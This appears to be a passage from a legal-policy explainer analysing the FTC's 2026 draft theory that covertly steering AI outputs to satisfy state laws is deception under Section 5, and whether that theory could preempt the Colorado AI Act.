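The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) compared the FTC's theory with what the companies tell their users. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%." Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when they look accurate. Google, DeepSeek, Gab AI and xAI publish similar warnings. ICLE adds that a court might dismiss a phrase like "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery, the vague boasting that no reasonable buyer relies on. It doubts that the FTC has a viable case on this evidence.

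The warnings help the companies less than ICLE thinks. They disclose that the system makes mistakes, which the FTC already excuses, but not that the company chose to pursue some other aim. Similarly, a financial adviser who warns clients that forecasts can be wrong still hasn't disclosed that he earns a commission on the fund he recommends.

ICLE's stronger point is that none of these companies promises complete ideological neutrality. Their slogans also differ. Anthropic advertises safety alongside accuracy, so a customer who reads the ad knows that accuracy is not the only goal. xAI advertises "unfiltered answers," so it would be more exposed to a deception claim if it secretly filtered them.

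Where a company has made no clear promise, the FTC must rely on an implied one. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, considers this the weak point in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). He cites the FTC's *International Harvester* decision, about tractors whose fuel could spray out and injure people. The agency's staff had argued that selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners refused to call pure omissions deceptive, because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits." They treated the silence as an unfair practice instead, because of the injuries. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in its AI draft, so its deception theory has to succeed on its own.

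The FTC can answer that it relies on real advertisements, whereas its staff in the tractor case relied on the company's silence. That answer works only against companies whose advertisements make specific claims. Moriarty also notes that the implied promise could extend much further. Users might equally expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or to learn only from lawfully acquired data. A later FTC could use the same reasoning to regulate AI companies much more heavily, which the administration does not want.

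### "Accuracy" and "ideology"

Arnold & Porter observes that the FTC does not define "accuracy," "objectivity," "ideological objectives" or "best output." PPC Land adds that the agency does not distinguish forbidden steering from the routine safety training that nearly every developer does.

Public Knowledge and its partners argue that the idea of accuracy stops making sense for language models. It works for software that detects a disease, because doctors can check the diagnosis, but it's harder to apply to software that evaluates job applications. They call the idea "incoherent" for a chatbot's behavior as a whole, and compare it to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. After its initial training, a model only continues text in statistically likely ways. To make it useful, developers have to train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better, so there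 was never a neutral version for anyone to distort.

There is no neutral starting point, but the FTC doesn't always need one. If a company trained its model to give a false date for a battle, the answer would be wrong by any definition of accuracy. But state discrimination laws mostly concern decisions such as whom to interview or who gets a loan, where accuracy depends on what the system is supposed to predict. Hiring software may accurately copy an employer's past choices but be poor at finding good workers. Correcting it could make it more accurate at the task the employer cares about.

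An employer who buys such software presumably also wants it to be legal to use. If so, a reasonable customer would expect the vendor to follow discrimination law, and doing so would not be steering. The FTC would have a better case if the vendor advertised that it made no such adjustments.

### The First Amendment objection

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange the posts they show. It had earlier given full protection to video games, which also respond to their users. Fentonmiller applies these cases to chatbots, arguing that what the FTC calls steering is what the Court calls editing. ICLE agrees and adds that the First Amendment protects users' interest in receiving the answers.

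Several groups that dislike state AI laws oppose the FTC's draft policy statement on these grounds. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) endorsed the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state rules, but warned that Section 5 is "not a blank check" for policing speech. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with part of the draft, but described OpenAI's decision to make a model less sycophantic as a "subjective editorial decision." Cato thinks laws like Colorado's 2026 version also violate free speech.

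The FTC's examples make its position harder to defend. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that the agency has marked one side of a political debate as suspect by singling out "equity" and "historical injustices." Courts are especially hostile to rules that target a viewpoint. A future FTC could use the same theory against a model's answers on vaccines or climate change.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial judgment. Moriarty similarly thinks the draft's legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' output, so a company may build as "woke" a chatbot as it likes if it doesn't claim otherwise.

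This reply is convincing when a company has made a specific false claim. ICLE and Public Knowledge both accept that the FTC can bring such cases, and TechFreedom (2026) notes that the agency has generally avoided First Amendment trouble by staying well within its authority over commerce. The reply is less convincing when the only promise of accuracy is implied, because the FTC would then have to decide which answers were distorted. In 2004 it refused to make that kind of judgment about Fox News, whose slogan was "Fair and Balanced." Timothy Muris, then the chairman, said the First Amendment leaves that evaluation "to the American people, not a government agency."

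According to Moriarty, Ferguson raised a similar objection when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department. He dissented, saying that the FTC's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so he may have had a reason that doesn't apply here. But the draft contains the same tension. In a footnote, the FTC says a law restricting truthful speech because it might lead someone else to discriminate "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny." If the First Amendment protects an AI system's answers from regulation by Colorado, it also protects them from regulation by the FTC.

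The objection is probably weaker for AI systems other than chatbots. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects a function only if it is "inherently expressive." A chatbot's essay on the Civil War fits that description better than a credit score does.

### Can the FTC require a disclaimer?

Requiring disclosure still raises a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information." Public Knowledge and its partners argue that a notice disclosing "ideological objectives" is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the FTC would be forcing companies to condemn their own products.

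They are probably right about that notice. But a notice that software adjusts its rankings to comply with a named state law is much closer to a plain fact, so the objection is weakest in the cases the FTC wants to use against the states.

Fentonmiller doubts that disclosure would work even for a company that wanted to comply. His example is Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but also advertises that it "tells you the truth." Users might be confused by the two claims together, he argues, and the FTC could then treat the disclosure as ineffective. This seems a little far-fetched, since people who choose a Catholic chatbot presumably expect Catholic answers.

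Public Knowledge and its partners would prefer disclosures that don't require a company to characterize its own values, such as a standardized "model card," similar to a nutrition label, or the system prompt. A system prompt is the set of written instructions that a developer gives a model before a user types anything. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. The administration already lets companies that sell AI to the government disclose their prompts as evidence of ideological choices. But a prompt would not reveal everything, because a developer can also steer a model through training.

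## Would the deception argument override a state law in court?

If the FTC is right that a company deceives its customers when it secretly adjusts its AI to satisfy a state law, the company would be liable under Section 5, but the state law would still stand. To displace it, someone would have to show that the law itself conflicts with the FTC Act, and one company's dishonest response to the law doesn't establish that conflict.

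The FTC concedes in its draft policy statement that "the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law." The Act also doesn't take over the whole field of consumer protection. ICLE points out that no court has read it that way, and that states have long enforced their own laws against deception, some of them modeled on Section 5. That leaves conflict preemption, which applies when a company can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Even then, courts presume that federal law leaves state law alone unless displacing it was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress," as Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*.

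### What the two versions of the Colorado AI Act require

The FTC's main example is the Colorado AI Act, which has two versions. As of December 2026, neither has ever been in force.

The 2024 version (SB 24-205) covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to the abstract of the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) reports that the law defined this discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people in protected groups. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a tool that nobody had designed to discriminate. Companies using these systems also had to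 write risk management policies and assess the systems' likely effects.

The 2026 version (SB 26-189) drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). It also drops the risk policies and assessments. Most of the remaining duties are disclosures. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must tell their customers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain what part the tool played, and the applicant can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable.

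The 2026 version also exempts general chatbots, as long as nobody markets them for these decisions and their usage policies forbid using them that way. The law would therefore usually not cover a chatbot that slants its answer to a history question, the kind of distortion the FTC describes most vividly.

The FTC's remaining objection is about liability. Under the 2026 version, AI companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. But Arnold & Porter notes that a developer is not responsible for uses it didn't intend, and that the law divides responsibility by relative fault. Still, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability provisions may lead companies to keep the safeguards that the legislature stopped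 requiring. That gives the FTC some support, since a law can change how companies behave without requiring the change.

### A hiring tool that favors men

A conflict might arise if a hiring tool recommended 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and its maker then retrained it to recommend 50 of each.

Neither version of the Colorado law requires equal numbers. The 2024 version would have required the maker to take reasonable care to guard against foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination, which probably meant investigating the gap and fixing it unless the job justified it. The 2026 version doesn't impose that duty, but the employer and the maker may each be liable for their share of the fault if the gap amounts to discrimination under existing state law.

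Whether the maker deceived anyone depends on what it changed and what it told employers. Suppose the original tool marked people down for employment gaps that didn't predict job performance. Removing that factor would make the tool fairer and more accurate, so the FTC would have little basis for a deception claim.

Now suppose the original scores did predict performance, and the maker simply replaced ten higher-scoring men with ten lower-scoring women. If it still advertised a ranking based purely on predicted performance, it would be misleading employers, and the FTC would have a good case. (The maker and the employer might also have a problem under federal employment law, which since 1991 has barred adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. If Colorado did require such an adjustment, that statute would be a much better basis for preemption than Section 5.)

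The maker could fix the Section 5 problem, though, by telling employers about the adjustment. Colorado law allows that disclosure, and the FTC's deception theory doesn't forbid the adjustment itself.

In fact, the 2026 version would require some of this disclosure. A developer would have to notify customers of any update likely to materially affect a tool's outputs, and of changes to how it reduces risk. Going from 60 and 40 to 50 and 50 would almost certainly count. This doesn't fully solve the FTC's problem, because the law doesn't clearly require the developer to give its reasons, and a tool that produced equal numbers from the start would need no update notice. But it is odd to say the law causes secrecy when it requires developers to report such changes.

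### Could a company obey both laws?

In some cases about drug labels, the Supreme Court has found that companies truly could not obey both state and federal law. ICLE cites *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which state law required makers of generic drugs to give stronger warnings, but federal law prevented them from changing their labels without the federal government's help.

An AI company can add a notice to its product without such help, so its position is closer to that of the drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found that the label's warning was inadequate. The company argued that federal regulation of its label made it impossible to give a stronger warning. The Supreme Court called impossibility "a demanding defense" and rejected the argument because the company could have strengthened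 the warning on its own.

The FTC makes the defense even harder by accepting that honest disclosure may prevent deception. If disclosure does prevent it, a company can obey both laws by disclosing.

In a comment for 20 states and the District of Columbia, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) said that no state law had created the "impossible" situations the FTC describes. The states have an interest in saying so. ICLE also knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5, and its view is stronger evidence because it shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state AI rules.

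The FTC also says, correctly, that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. If a state required vendors to adjust their rankings and to advertise that they hadn't, federal law would probably override the advertising requirement. But the FTC has not identified a law like that.

A conflict could also arise if Section 5 required disclosure so detailed that no company could provide it. The FTC has left this possibility open by saying little about what would be enough. But a court would have to decide what the statute requires, and it's hard to believe that Congress banned deception in a way that no honest company could comply with.

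### Does state law push companies to hide what they do?

The FTC has a better argument under obstruction, the other branch of conflict preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because they press developers to change outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully.

Developers may be unable to disclose every change, because retraining a large model can alter its behavior in many small ways and they may not know all of them. Full disclosure can also be legally risky. If the maker of the hiring tool announces that it found and corrected a gap between men and women, women may use the announcement to sue over the old version, and men may use it to sue over the new one. The company's lawyers might prefer to fix the tool quietly. If many vendors did that, employers would be buying tools under a false impression,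 partly because of state law.

The Supreme Court has accepted an argument of this general kind. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety standard let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints, because the Department of Transportation wanted to phase in a mix of devices. The Court held that this standard preempted a state lawsuit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag. Honda could have installed one without violating federal law, but a state duty to do so would have interfered with the department's plan.

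The FTC has no comparable plan that a state law could obstruct. Section 5 bans deception in general terms and contains no policy on how AI companies should balance accuracy against fairness. ICLE argues that obstruction is especially hard to prove because Section 5 is so general and because federal and state consumer law have long coexisted. It also quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning in a 2019 case that judges must look for a preemptive purpose in a statute's "text and structure."

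The argument from pressure would also count against almost any law that makes companies liable, because liability gives them a reason to hide something. Carmakers may want to hide defects because of product safety law, and people may want to hide income because it is taxed, but nobody thinks these laws conflict with the laws against fraud. The government punishes the concealment and leaves the underlying law in place.

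The FTC's own record also complicates the deception argument. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites the agency's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its stores. The FTC found that the system had harmed consumers, "especially" Black, Asian, Latino and women consumers, and faulted the company for not testing its accuracy. If the FTC has used Section 5 against biased AI, it is harder to argue that state laws against biased AI defeat the purpose of Section 5. But the Rite Aid case was about unfairness, so it doesn't settle what counts as deception.

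EPIC's claim that complying with a state AI law cannot violate Section 5 is too broad. A vendor could follow Colorado law and still violate Section 5 by lying about its product in an advertisement.

Even if a court accepted the obstruction argument, it would not necessarily invalidate all of Colorado's law. In its press release, the FTC claimed preemption only "to the extent" of a conflict. The notices to job applicants and the right to human review don't require anyone to alter a model's outputs, so they should remain in force.

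### What can a policy statement do?

Even in final form, the FTC's policy statement would not bind courts or create new legal duties. If the FTC sued a company for ignoring the statement, it would still have to prove that the company violated Section 5. Steptoe notes that the draft does not preempt any state law, even though the FTC argues in it that some may be preempted.

The FTC could bind a whole industry by adopting a trade regulation rule, but Congress made that procedure slow. According to Jung, the agency must publish an advance notice and then a proposed rule, take comments on both, analyze the rule's effects before and after, and probably hold hearings on disputed facts. It must also show that the deceptive practice is "prevalent," either from its past orders or from information indicating a widespread pattern. That would be difficult because the FTC has yet to identify an AI company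 that secretly distorted its outputs to satisfy a state. A rule takes about seven years, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Even a formal FTC rule can override state law only within limits. In *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court in New York set aside an FTC rule on vocational schools, partly because the rule claimed to preempt state laws that frustrated its purpose. The court found this too broad because Congress had not meant FTC rules to replace state law across a whole field. In *American Financial Services v. FTC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule banning some harsh debt collection tactics that certain states allowed. IAPP explains that the court upheld it because the FTC had written it to displace state law only where the two directly conflicted.

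These cases weaken the current theory. In *Katharine Gibbs*, the FTC argued that state laws frustrated the purpose of a detailed rule, and it failed to displace them. It would now have to persuade a court, without any such rule, that state laws frustrate the purpose of Section 5 in general.

Section 5 could directly displace a state law that actually ordered companies to deceive people, so Jung goes slightly too far in concluding that the FTC must issue a rule before it can preempt state AI laws. But a rule would at least define a specific practice that a court could compare with what the state requires.

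The FTC could move faster by suing a single company, and the resulting order would bind that company. But an order based on deception would normally forbid only the misleading claim and leave the company free to adjust its model openly, so it would give the company no reason to disobey Colorado's law.

A court might give little weight to the FTC's opinion that a conflict exists. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar opinion from the Food and Drug Administration, which had declared in the introduction to a 2006 regulation that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Court did so partly because the agency had not asked for comments on the declaration and had reversed its longstanding position. It said that an agency's explanation of how state law affects a federal program can be persuasive, but it did not defer to the agency's conclusion that federal law preempts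 state law. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), another drug label case, the Court added that an agency can create a conflict with state law only through action that carries the force of law, which a policy statement does not.

The FTC has avoided one of the FDA's mistakes by taking comments. TechFreedom (2026) urged it to do so in March, noting that a federal appeals court once gave FTC interpretations considerable respect partly because the agency had taken comments. The other problem remains, because the FTC has historically encouraged states to pass their own laws against deceptive practices. TechFreedom also found only 13 consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website, and none appeared to have led to a decision on the merits. The FTC's earlier statements on deception and unfairness summarized settled law, but there is almost no settled law on AI for it to summarize.

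Ferguson once shared some of these concerns. In a 2024 dissent, before he became chairman, he criticized agencies that "attempt to announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement."

### The xAI lawsuit did not test the theory

A federal court has halted enforcement of the 2024 Colorado law, but it did not endorse the FTC's argument. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the guarantee of equal protection. Three days later the court stopped Colorado from enforcing it. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order, while Arnold & Porter calls it a stay. Arnold & Porter also says the court did not rule on the merits and acted because the legislature was likely to replace the law soon.

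The legislature replaced the 2024 law in May, before it was due to take effect on June 30. Arnold & Porter's account from late July mentions no later ruling on the merits. Courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot, so xAI would probably have to challenge the new version to get such a ruling.

The Justice Department's equal protection argument is also quite different from the FTC's. It concerns whether a state makes companies treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. If the 2024 law did that, disclosure to customers would not have made it constitutional, whereas the FTC's theory depends almost entirely on what customers know. The judge also could not have been endorsing the FTC's draft, because the agency published it in July, more than two months after the court's order.

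The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by then. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, although companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. Arnold & Porter advises developers to prepare to comply and to keep records showing that they changed their models' outputs for legitimate reasons that they disclosed. If a company ignores the law and Colorado sues, the company can raise the FTC's theory as a defense, but the court may reject it.
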